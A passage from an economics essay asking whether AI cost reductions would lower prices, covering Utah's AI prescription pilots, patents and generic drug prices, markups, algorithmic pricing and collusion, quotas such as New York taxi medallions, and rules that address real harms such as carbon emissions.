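| 3 | Later patients | One checks a tenth of cases, and any with a side effect | about $1 |

Nolla charges from $4.99 a month. On these assumptions, the reviews in stage 1 would cost four months of a patient's fees, and those in stage 3 about six days' worth. The required human time sets a minimum price, which Utah lowers by requiring less of that time as evidence of safety comes in.

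To move to the next stage, Nolla must show that physicians agree with at least 95 percent of its decisions and that no patient has been seriously harmed, and it must get the state's written approval. These tests are sensible but small. Even if none of 500 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That may be enough evidence for acne cream, but a riskier drug would need far more patients. The pilot ends in October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

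About three months into the older pilot, a clinician still had to authorise every Doctronic refill, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter that called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The state replied the next day and kept the pilot running.

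Two legal questions could stop other states from copying Utah. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether a company is liable for its software's mistakes as a doctor is. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's article whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal approval, which a state cannot waive.

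### Patents and copyright

A patent lets an inventor stop others from selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In 2013 Gilead launched sofosbuvir, a cure for hepatitis C, at $84,000 for a 12-week course. Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at Liverpool, and his colleagues estimated that the pills for a course cost between $68 and $136 to make, so full automation could have cut the price by at most $136. Competition cut it far more. After a rival drug came out, Gilead's average discount to American insurers and government programmes reached about 46 percent in 2015.

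After patents expire, prices depend mostly on the number of sellers. The US Food and Drug Administration found that generic drugs sell for about 39 percent less than the brand did when there is one generic maker, and about 95 percent less when there are six or more. Copyright similarly keeps up the prices of films and software, which already cost almost nothing to copy.

AI could weaken patents without any change in the law. American courts have ruled that an inventor must be a person, and that a work with no human author gets no copyright. If machines did all the inventing, rivals could copy the results at once. Companies would then keep their methods secret or press Congress to protect machine inventions. The usual argument for patents is that inventors need to recover the cost of research, and cheaper research weakens that argument. Drug trials would remain expensive, though, because a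 new drug has to be tested in patients for months or years.

### Whether markups are rising

Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American company charged 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 and 61 percent above it in 2016. They inferred markups by comparing a company's sales with its spending on inputs it can adjust quickly. The size of the rise is disputed, because much of it disappears if marketing and management count among those inputs. Even if the estimate is right, prices rose by a third relative to costs over 36 years, or less than 1 percent a year, and a tenfold fall in costs would far outweigh that.

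AI companies charge much larger markups. GPT-4o sold for about 14 times what it cost to run, but that price also had to pay for training. If training a model costs $1 billion and each answer brings in 0.464 cents more than it costs to produce, the company has to sell about 216 billion answers to break even. A company can therefore charge a high markup on each answer and still make no profit.

How long a company's lead lasts is a better sign of market power. Epoch AI's price data suggest that rivals catch up quickly. Models that anyone can download add to the pressure, since any data centre can run them and sell the same answers. The large and lasting profits have been in chips, where there are fewer sellers. Competition among AI companies could weaken if the best models became too expensive for more than one or two of them to train.

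### Pricing software

Two petrol stations on the same road usually hold each other's prices down, because the one that cuts its price wins customers from the other. If both use software that matches a price cut within minutes, neither gains by cutting, and both can charge more without speaking to each other.

German petrol stations began using pricing software widely in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues estimated in 2020 that in places with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both had adopted it and did not change when only one had. In a simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues that year, simple learning programs with no instruction to cooperate learned to keep prices high by punishing any program that undercut them.

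These effects are on margins. A petrol station's margin is a small part of its price, so a 28 percent increase in the margin adds only a few cents to a gallon. When production costs almost nothing, the margin is nearly the whole price, and a few sellers using software that sets prices for long-run profit could keep the price near what a monopolist would charge. The main protection would be new competitors, if entry were legal and cheap.

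In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, partly because the software used private data from competing buildings. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using recent data of that kind.

### Whether AI would loosen these limits

AI could help builders and small firms with paperwork. Software can already draft a permit application or check a building plan against the local code, which would help small builders most because they spread such costs over fewer houses. The AI agents that Siegel expects to bargain for customers would make it easier to leave an overpriced seller. But AI can also help people block building projects. A British service called Objector uses it to write letters against planning applications, and if planning offices receive many more objections, they will not work faster.

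As costs fall, the case for reform gets stronger, but so does the protected firms' reason to resist it. Suppose ten firms share the quota in the city that allows 1,000 contract reviews a year, and a review costs $40 to produce. If the quota ended, buyers would gain $3.6 million a year, or $36 for each review they would then buy. The firms would lose $360,000 a year, or $36,000 each. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake tend to win such fights because they are the ones who organise.

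New York's taxis show how technology can undermine a quota and how a government can impose a new one. The city had kept the number of taxi permits, called medallions, near 13,000 for decades, and in 2014 a medallion sold for more than $1 million. Uber's drivers did not need one. Within about four years medallions were selling for less than $200,000, which ruined many drivers who had borrowed to buy them. In 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars. Owners of whatever AI makes valuable may seek similar protection, but Uber's success suggests that their customers may find a way around it.

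### Limits that answer to real harms

Some laws that raise prices also cover or prevent harm that somebody would otherwise bear. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace releases about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a charge of $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide would add about $200 to its price. Even if robots made the steel for very little, the gas would do the same damage, and a price without the charge would be too low. Building codes that stop houses from collapsing and rules that keep them off flood plains have the same justification.

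A cap on taxi permits or on reviews is a political choice about who receives the rent, and a legislature can end it at any time. The length of a patent is also a political choice, although the rent from a patent helps pay for invention. Many rules serve a useful purpose and also create rents. A height limit may preserve a neighbour's sunlight as well as the value of the neighbour's house, and medical licensing protects patients from bad doctors while limiting competition among doctors.

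Better machines should weaken the case for some of these rules but not others. A physician's review of an AI prescription is worth paying for while the software makes mistakes that a physician would catch, but less so as those mistakes become rare. Limits on pollution and on building in flood plains would matter more if robots built ten times as much and burned ten times as much fuel.
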